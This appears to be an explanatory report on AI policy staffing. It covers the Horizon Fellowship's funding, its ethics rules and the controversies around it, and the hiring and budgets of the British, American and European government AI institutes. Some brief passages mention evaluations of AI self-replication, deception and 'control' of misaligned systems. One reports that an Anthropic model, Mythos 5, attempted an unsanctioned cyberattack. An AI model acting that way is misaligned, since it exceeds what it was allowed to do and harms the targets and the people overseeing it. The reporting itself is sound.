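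Training runs from January to March, part-time and online, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May they look for a host, choosing which offices to approach while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. The fellow and the office must both agree to the placement. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot recalled someone comparing the process to a dating app. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place.

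Horizon pays the salary from the start of the placement, usually in the summer, and the host organisation supervises and directs the fellow's work. Junior fellows stay for six months. Other fellows stay for a year and may be able to renew once.

| Level | Typical experience | Base salary in 2023 | Base salary for 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $70,000 | $78,000 |
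| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $105,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | — | $190,000 or more |

Horizon adds $17,000 for benefits and smaller sums for professional development and moving costs. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he wanted pay to be high enough not to deter people, but not so high that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks, so congressional offices and agencies get people with more experience.

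The host gets a fellow's help for free, along with a long trial of a possible employee. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. An earlier assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service* by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, put the figure at 100% for the fellows who had finished by then, but cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. Most people who apply for a year in government want to work there, so some would have done so without the fellowship. Still, all the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service.

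### What the rules allow

The best-known account of the programme is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023. It names the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and the rest of the federal government. The Act suits executive agencies, which use it to borrow people from universities, state governments and nonprofits, but the relevant rules for Congress are each chamber's ethics rules.

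The House forbids "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that tops up the public funds for a member's office. In 1977 a House ethics committee decided that free labour was no different from money. This would have ruled out fellows, but the committee made an exception for programmes that mainly educate the participant and do not give special interests an undue advantage. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) still includes the exception and gives an example. A scientist whose drug company keeps paying her may spend a year with the Science Committee if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

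The Senate has a similar test. Under guidance from the Senate Ethics Committee (2021), the supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* also requires supervisors to report anyone who works in an office for more than four weeks on outside pay. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed forms that Senate offices had filed up to mid-2018 and compared the two chambers in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*.

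| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the fellowship | Mainly to educate the fellow | Mainly to educate the fellow |
| Work the fellow may not do | Anything that directly or indirectly benefits the sponsor | Issues related to the interests of the company or industry that pays |
| Reporting | The sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing; POGO found no requirement to report pay | The supervisor reports the source and amount of pay at hiring, every quarter and at departure |

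Supporters usually defend these fellowships by arguing that Congress needs the help, but the stronger that argument is, the harder it is to describe the fellow as mainly a student. The educational test in the Senate guidance distinguishes a programme that educates the fellow from one that mainly gets the office's official work done. A fellow who joins an office because nobody there understands AI is doing official work. Fellows surely learn a great deal from a year in Congress as well, and both chambers have accepted them on these terms for decades.

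### Growth since 2022

Zwetsloot got the idea for Horizon while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He met people with excellent technical knowledge but no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted somewhere to send the technical people first.

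Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try the idea and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class of the Technology Policy Fellowship. The program became the Horizon Fellowship once Zwetsloot had his own nonprofit to run it. In its first year of independence, Horizon spent $2.66 million. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was training and placing another 35 that year, its largest cohort so far, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*.

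In the summer of 2026, Horizon added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people to executive branch offices to work on AI security as soon as possible. Opportunity Desk, a website that lists fellowships, carried the call for applications. Horizon's regular fellowship takes almost a year from application to first day at work. To fill these posts quickly, Horizon looks for people who already have government or policy experience, so the new programme does less to bring in outsiders.

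TechCongress is narrower, because its main fellowship places people only in Congress. Fellows serve for a year after three weeks of orientation. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the 2026 cohort, its sixteenth, whose subjects include AI, data privacy and export controls. Horizon's cohort is larger but is spread across Congress, agencies and think tanks, so TechCongress may well have as many technologists on Capitol Hill as Horizon. The two programmes also share events, and TechCongress published a photograph of both sets of fellows at its launch in January 2026.

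The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) needed only two months in 2023 to set up an AI cohort for Congress because it already had a system for placing fellows. Its directory of fellows goes back to 1973, and POGO found that it had over 30 partner organisations, many of them scientific societies. The partners choose and pay their own fellows, and AAAS helps to place them. Host offices had known AAAS for 50 years by 2023, while Horizon had to build a reputation with them from nothing. This may be one reason Horizon attracted more suspicion.

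### Politico's report of October 2023

Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries it traced to Open Philanthropy. Schumer was relying on three senators to help him develop AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. All three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, CSET and RAND.

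Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico described the couple's and the organization's ties to the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, and Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, who ran Anthropic.

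Photographs from inside the closed AI Insight Forum in September 2023 showed at least two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation".

### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who directed POGO's work on congressional oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. In his view, the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, which he called "a conflict of interest".

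Calling the fellows the industry's staff goes too far. Open Philanthropy was a foundation with ties to AI companies, and Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to a profile by fundsforNGOs. The financial ties are still a fair concern. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and had bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy, which addresses personal enrichment, but he would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

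It is much less clear whether the policies would help Anthropic or OpenAI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would protect the leading companies because only a few companies could cope with it. Levine replied that the rules would apply only to the most powerful models, so the burden would fall on rich companies rather than small ones. Altman had asked Congress for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it that June because it looked like "picking winners". Since the two companies' leaders disagreed about licensing, it is hard to argue that the fellows were serving the commercial interests of both.

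Stretton's objection is stronger if the sponsor's interest is in policy rather than profit. Open Philanthropy openly wanted Washington to do more about catastrophic risks from AI, and a funder can want a law passed without making money from it. The written rules barely cover this kind of interest. The Senate's restriction, as POGO quotes it, concerns the company or industry that provides the money, which fits a drug company better than a foundation promoting a cause. The House bars work that brings "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, and it is debatable whether progress on a charity's favourite issue is such a benefit. Stretton was asking for a stricter standard than either chamber clearly imposes.

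Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, choose people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or steer them to particular offices. But Politico found a document, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022, that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". The same document praised ideological diversity and said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. By late 2023, Horizon's description of the programme did not include the sentence about shared interests. The document does not prove that anyone rejected sceptics, but it shows that the programme initially invited people who shared its funder's interests, which could affect who applied even if the selection was fair.

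Horizon's better reply is that the host office is in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator made the decisions. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked to advance the committee's own priorities, including American competitiveness. Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. These offices had good reason to play down their dependence on outsiders, but a senator can ignore a fellow's advice or end the placement. However, an office often wants a fellow because its own staff know little about the subject, so they can more easily check whether the fellow's advice suits the senator's politics than whether it describes the technology fairly.

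Levine and Zwetsloot also pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS place privately funded fellows in Congress. This shows that Horizon's practice was ordinary, but it doesn't answer Stretton, whose organisation had been criticising that practice for years. POGO also has congressional fellows, under rules that other sponsors could adopt. The fellows must agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and POGO limits contact with them during the placement to practical matters such as pay.

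House committees had 2,233 staff in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023, according to figures compiled in Lenhart's *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (2026). Most of the fall came in 1995, when Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, kept a promise to cut committee staff by a third. As late as October 2026, no House member appeared to have a personal aide working only on AI, according to Irwin's *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...* (2026). Lenhart, a former congressional technologist, argues that lobbyists now heavily influence much legislation or write it themselves. Zwetsloot similarly said in 2023 that Congress needed its own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

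The shortage is a good reason to want fellows, but it does not settle who should pay them. Congress could hire the same people itself for a tiny share of the federal budget. Until it does, many offices must choose between a fellow funded by a philanthropy and a briefing from a company.

### Disclosure

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the connection to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and the AI companies. He called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from" and asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through an apparently independent foundation.

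Horizon named its fellows and described their backgrounds on its website, which is how Politico knew that Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI. Levine described Horizon as separate from Open Philanthropy, which had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows even when it was paying for all of them. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. But he did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant.

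Tax filings have since shown where some of the money came from. The *Horizon Institute for Public Service* page in Grantable's database of grants shows a total of $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. The next two largest funders were the National Philanthropic Trust, with $7.5 million, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $6.5 million. Both manage giving accounts for other people, so the filings do not identify the donors behind another 47% of the money, and the public can't tell whether those donors have any connection to effective altruism.

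The Senate's own disclosure form would do little to reveal who funds Horizon, because fellows must state who pays them, and a Horizon fellow would correctly name Horizon. POGO found the same gap at an institute that promotes Asian Pacific American political representation. Its fellows properly named the institute as their sponsor, but the forms did not show that Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute helped fund its programme.

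Many fellows did not file the required forms. POGO compared the forms on file with AAAS's list of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, and found both required forms for only 30% of the placements. For 2017–18, the share was half. About 14% of the 442 reports on outside pay that the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 left out the source of the money. At the time, people could read the reports only by visiting a Senate office, and the House had no such reports.

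Skaggs was right about disclosure. It would burden Horizon very little, and it would let a senator's constituents judge the funder's influence for themselves. The reply that Horizon is independent of its donors would also be more persuasive if people knew who all the donors were.

### Present harms and distant ones

Raji told Politico that attention to existential danger would draw lawmakers away from harms AI systems were already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and weakened privacy. Unlike Stretton's worry, hers would remain even if every fellow were honest about money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He wanted to know how likely these events were and what evidence supported the claims.

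Their argument assumes that Congress has limited attention for AI. Venkatasubramanian thought that Congress might legislate on AI once and then lose interest, in which case a bill about catastrophic risk would use up the chance to pass one about discrimination. Raji added that the effective altruists were better funded and much better organised than civil rights groups. Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and others had held a Capitol Hill briefing that September, which Senator Cory Booker attended, but Raji felt that these groups were badly outmatched.

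A spokesperson for RAND replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Some Horizon fellows worked on subjects other than catastrophic risk. One early fellow helped run a government programme that sent out free COVID tests and masks. Others worked on checking AI tools for fairness, one of Raji's concerns, and on technology infrastructure in Africa. Zwetsloot said that fellows and hosts chose their own subjects and that Horizon took no position on which risks mattered most.

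These examples show that Horizon did not confine fellows to catastrophic risk, but he picked the examples himself, and nobody has published a count of what all the fellows worked on. Contrary to the prediction about attention, Congress did not lose interest after 2023, and members were still introducing AI bills in 2026. But that attention may not be divided fairly among AI issues. In a short-staffed office, the subject that the only AI expert knows best is likely to get more time than the others, even if nobody intends that.

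### Export controls and the attack from the right

The criticism in 2023 came mainly from government watchdogs and researchers concerned with civil rights, but two years later it came from conservatives. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices had taken Horizon fellows. Fellows had also worked in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recruited some too.

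The policy at issue had also changed. The Examiner focused on export controls, which limit the sale of advanced computer chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls", and another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

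Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had also hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies offer their best products to American customers before foreign ones. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

Horizon replied, much as it had in 2023, that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors hold views across the spectrum, and that the host directs the work. A source close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows doubted the case for export controls and some had published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI. Nine Republican offices took fellows, which supports Horizon's reply, because an office would be unlikely to take a fellow whose politics it opposed.

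The Examiner also repeated Stretton's old remark about the AI industry putting its staff into Congress, but the remark doesn't fit this case well. Export controls restrict sales by Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, and Altman had disputed one argument for the GAIN AI Act by saying that American companies were not short of advanced chips. If fellows were pushing for these measures, they were pushing for something that parts of the industry opposed. The charge about policy interests is stronger because it doesn't depend on a company profiting.

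David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked effective altruist funders more broadly, treating their grants as a campaign to frighten the government into regulating AI. The attacks were still going on in September 2026, when *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the administration's complaints that the movement promotes AI "doom". Critics of the administration answered that these complaints were a distraction from the public's own growing concern about AI. The critics have a point, since tracing an argument to its funder does not show that the argument is wrong. But the fact that many voters share a funder's fears is no defence of its fellowship programme, because fellows in a senator's office may help draft bills, which few voters can do.

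### Access and influence on legislation

Horizon clearly gives its fellows access to the legislative process. They have worked for senators who led on AI, sat in on closed meetings and joined the committees where members negotiate the text of bills. The stronger claim that they influenced legislation requires some evidence that a bill would have been different, or would not have existed, if the office had taken another fellow or none.

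POGO had better evidence in an older case, enough to establish that a fellow worked on a bill his sponsor wanted. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 for a fellowship with a Senate energy committee. The society lobbied for a nuclear research measure that became part of a large energy bill. Reinke wrote on the society's blog that he had worked on the bill and its amendments, and Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name when it passed the Senate. But POGO could not find out which sections he had worked on, and it did not accuse the society of planting him there to change the law.

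Nothing comparable has come out about a Horizon fellow and an AI bill. For the GAIN AI Act, the evidence consists of a fellow in Banks's office, a bill that many effective altruists would like, and a refusal to comment. While the fellow was there, Banks's staff had also written letters with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about Nvidia's dealings with China. The fellow may have suggested all of this, but it is just as plausible that Banks was already worried about China and took on a fellow who could help.

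Export controls had many other supporters. In April 2026 FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, endorsed 15 export control bills and reported that it had briefed congressional staff on the subject the week before. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved at least two such bills by 44 votes to none (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The same committee had once hosted the fellow whom Horizon praised for supporting export controls, and she may have helped to make the case there. But concern about China explains a unanimous vote by members of both parties much better than one fellow's influence does.

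The origin of the licensing proposal is no easier to trace. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on his proposal. By then Altman had already publicly asked Congress for licensing. Jeff Alstott of RAND, which had large grants from Open Philanthropy, had written a detailed licensing plan and claimed in April 2023 to have shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. Alstott was not a Horizon fellow. If Open Philanthropy's money did affect the licensing proposal, it seems at least as likely to have done so through a written plan from an expert at a famous think tank as through one junior member of a senator's staff.

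Technology companies also have access to congressional staff. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that about a dozen congressional aides, some of them working on a federal AI bill, took an industry-funded trip to Austin in June 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Fellows have an advantage over lobbyists because they work in the office all year and their colleagues come to trust them. But there are few fellows, and they compete with a great deal of other advice.

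There is strong evidence that Horizon fellows had access to policymakers, but only weak evidence that they changed any particular bill. The evidence would probably be weak even if they had, because offices rarely reveal who drafted a clause and the House does not require them to report who pays their fellows. It is reasonable to expect that a knowledgeable person in a short-staffed office affects which problems the office notices and which experts it calls, but nobody has shown that the fellows had more influence than that.

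The fellows who stay on as congressional staff may matter most. By October 2023 the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its Horizon fellow full-time, after a placement in which the fellow worked mostly on implementing a law about chip manufacturing and scientific research. Once Congress pays the salary, the restrictions on outside-paid fellows no longer apply, and a former fellow can spend years on the subjects Stretton wanted to keep fellows away from.

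## Government AI safety institutes as employers of evaluators

Congress has mostly relied on outside funders for its AI expertise, but in 2023 the British government began hiring evaluators directly, and the United States and the European Union soon followed. People who had learned to test AI models could now work for a government as well as for an AI company or a small nonprofit. But the three government bodies differ so much in funding, legal power and political support that a career plan that worked at the British one could fail at the American one.

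### From one researcher to more than 100

When the investor Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's new taskforce in June 2023, its parent department employed about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher on frontier AI (the most capable models). The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks into Hogarth's term, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its research team had over 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. In late October, days before the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years.

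The team's combined experience had reached 168 years by January, according to Hogarth (2024) in *AI Safety Institute*, and the institute had 23 technical researchers. That is about seven years each, if both counts cover the same people. One veteran can add a decade to the total, but it still shows that Hogarth wanted experienced people. The institute's vacancies at the time included a head of engineering, a senior research scientist and team leaders, jobs that someone who had just finished a twelve-week course had little chance of getting.

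The AI Security Institute hoped to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024, and its *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives a figure of over 30 in May. For the following year, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives an outside estimate based on organisations' websites. The institute's own *About* page gives a higher figure, which is probably more reliable because an employer knows how many people it employs.

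| Date | Technical staff | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Taskforce |
| February 2024 | 23 | Institute |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Institute |
| September 2025 | 50, plus 25 other staff | Outside estimate |
| By 2026 | Over 100 | Institute |

The institute receives £66 million a year and has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. In October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised it another £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget.

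### How Britain hired people who could earn more elsewhere

The taskforce, which Hogarth described as a start-up inside government, was still subject to government rules. The Treasury controlled its spending in the usual way. Recruits had to follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and, after they left, the standard restrictions on former officials' next jobs. Those restrictions could matter a lot to a researcher who expected to return to an AI company.

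To get around the difficulty, the taskforce let some people keep their other jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped set up the research programme and left after about six months. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. The taskforce also partnered with other organisations, including the security company Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help.

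From the start, pay made it hard to recruit permanent staff. Hogarth wrote in his second progress report that the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Pay in machine learning had "ballooned", and the leading AI organisations also offered prestige and the chance to learn. The institute has since advertised technical posts with an allowance on top of the civil service salary, so it can pay researchers more than policy officials of the same grade.

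The taskforce could also offer researchers benefits other than pay. Companies had promised it deep access to their models, and researchers would be advising a government rather than a product team. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and knew how to get decisions made in Whitehall. Geoffrey Irving, a well-known safety researcher at Google DeepMind, joined in February 2024. A potential recruit had told Hogarth the previous July that he might find some good people but would probably never get someone like Irving.

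| Person | Came from | First role | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Research director, part-time | Still a research director in May 2024 |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Adviser on the research programme | Returned to academia and advocacy by February 2024 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Joined in October 2023 | Chief technology officer, then vice-chair |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit | Announced as a research director in October 2023 | Agreed to collaborate in other ways by February 2024 |
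| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Research director | Chief scientist |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford | Research director for societal impacts | Remained research director |

An institute has good reason to publicise famous recruits like these. Less prominent early recruits had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (an academic group at Berkeley), the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research or Microsoft, but the taskforce's first report does not give the number from each.

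In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wanted to hire already lived. It also agreed with Canada's new institute to create secondment routes between the two. That month the House of Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and, according to Research Professional News, urged the next government to keep letting it recruit the staff it needed.

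### What the institute's work means for training

Training programmes have to guess what employers will want, which is easier when a large employer publishes its plans. In early 2024 the British institute was testing whether models helped people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, how they affected individuals and society, what they could do when acting semi-autonomously, and how well their safeguards held up. For the tests on attacks, a microbiologist or security engineer who learns about AI may be more useful than an AI specialist who has read a little biology.

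The AI Security Institute has since broadened its work to include alignment and "control", which means overseeing an AI system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned. In autumn 2026 it released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a test and check their interpretation against the transcript. An agent may take many steps to finish a task, so evaluators need to be good at finding the few that matter. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so trainees can practise with an employer's tools before they apply.

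The institute's grants, worth over £15 million, support work outside government. A university group with a grant can hire a junior researcher whom the institute would have considered too inexperienced. The institute has also helped fellowships more directly, by supplying projects for GovAI's Applied Track in 2026. GovAI lists the institute, Google DeepMind and the US Senate among the places where alumni of its programmes went in 2025.

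If a government institute is much bigger than the other employers, programmes may train students for its current research agenda, which a minister can change before those students finish their PhDs.

### Britain's turn toward security

The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented its work as part of protecting national security and enabling economic growth. The institute would work more closely with the national security community and, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

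The change made little difference to evaluators of dangerous capabilities. Cyber and biological misuse had been priorities before the renaming, and Kyle still warned in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people using them. People trained to study discrimination by AI systems lost the most, but the institute kept some social research, including work on how AI could influence people's views and how society can become more resilient.

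The institute outlasted the Conservative government that created it, and in late 2026 ministers were giving it more work. It was evaluating the latest generation of models and helping to plan the response to serious incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The planning requires "new expertise and capabilities", which suggests more jobs for people who understand both AI agents and emergency response.

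The institute's weak point is that it needs companies' consent to access their models. MPs called this a "major concern" in 2024. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In October the institute still published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted an unsanctioned cyberattack, so the two were still working on related problems. But evaluators who cannot see a model before its release can do little to affect how the company releases it.

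The institute's leadership also changed. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford alongside her new role as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete was director by then, and the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to him that MPs had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting. The delay was minor, but Parliament will probably want more of the institute's time as its funding grows.

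### The American institute

The United States also established its institute in 2023, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its best-known technical recruit was Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety in April 2024. He left the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where ARC Evals began, to take the job, and had previously led a language-model alignment team at OpenAI and advised the British taskforce.

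Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 put the US institute at risk. Early that year NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recently hired employees, and because the institute was so new, most of its staff were recent hires. The Commerce Department then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mission to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards, according to Robertson in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put its full-time staff at ten that September, compared with 75 at the British institute.

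By March 2026, the US institute's focus areas were the spread of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries, according to NIST (2026). This mission differs from the original one but still requires evaluators, because testing how good a Chinese model is at cyberattacks takes many of the same skills as testing whether an American model is safe to release.

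In December 2025 CAISI tried to recruit AI experts by inviting them to express interest in working with it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that it had 17 tasks to carry out under the administration's AI plan. Experts could take federal jobs, come as guest researchers or work through nonprofit collaborations, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The last two options let CAISI, like the British taskforce, bring in people it might not be able to hire.

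Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The think tank says this is a fraction of what industry pays even a median AI specialist, and also criticises slow hiring. But $250,000 is high for governance work, where even Horizon's senior fellows start at $190,000. The ceiling is therefore a much bigger obstacle to hiring a machine-learning engineer from an AI company than to hiring someone from a think tank.

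The budget is a larger obstacle. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts the operating budget at $15 million. Forty salaries at the top federal rate would use up $10 million and leave nothing for computing. In January 2026 the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish CAISI in law, thought it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

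CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns held the post for less than a week in April, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026), and the Associated Press reports that the government fired him. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting director of CAISI.

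The centre also stopped publishing its findings. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that someone had told it to stop (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The timing is a little unclear, because NIST lists a completed assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. By November, the Associated Press was reporting the halt as fact. The halt affects recruitment as well as public information, because researchers build careers on work that others can read, and a post that produces only confidential findings will appeal less to academics.

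By then the centre had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress inconvenient results. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right, but a candidate deciding whether to leave a secure job would have seen two directors depart within four months.

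### The European AI Office

The European Commission, by contrast, needed people to enforce a law. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes both a network of safety institutes that grew out of the Bletchley summit and EU legislation that covers general-purpose AI systems. The AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, belongs to the network and enforces the EU's rules for those systems. The AI Act allows the Commission to request information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and fine its developer, while the British and American bodies depend on voluntary agreements.

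*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the EU AI Office had 50 full-time staff in September 2025. It classes all of them as governance staff, and its estimates for organisations of this type rely on a guess about what fraction of employees work on AI safety. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people at the office can test a model.

The Commission advertised the office's first technical jobs as contract posts. Contract staff are quicker to hire because they do not have to pass the general competition for permanent EU officials, but they have less job security. The office also needs people who can connect test results to legal duties. If an engineer shows that a model can help write malicious code, for example, someone else must decide whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act. This work suits lawyers and policy researchers with some technical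 training, including the GovAI alumni who have joined the office.

The AI Act also gives the EU's AI Office a more secure legal basis than its American counterpart has. The Commerce Department could rename its institute and change its mission without Congress, because no statute had authorised the institute. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to remove the AI Office's duties.

### Whether governments drained the nonprofits

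The nonprofits that test AI models are small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that METR, the successor to ARC Evals, had 31 full-time staff in September 2025, and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had 19. If a government hired five people from Apollo, it would take about a quarter of the staff. In 2023, when very few people had tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, losing one experienced evaluator could have delayed a project by months.

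Some people moved from nonprofits to governments. Christiano is the clearest case, and the British taskforce's early team included researchers with experience at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Chowdhury is a weaker example because her role as a research director ended within months, partly so that she could focus on other projects.

Staff numbers don't support the idea that the British institute grew mainly by taking people from the nonprofits. It has over 100 technical staff, while METR and Apollo together had about 50 people two years after they were founded. Most of the senior recruits it named came from companies and universities. Irving led Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team before he joined the institute, so the company's safety work may have suffered more than any nonprofit did.

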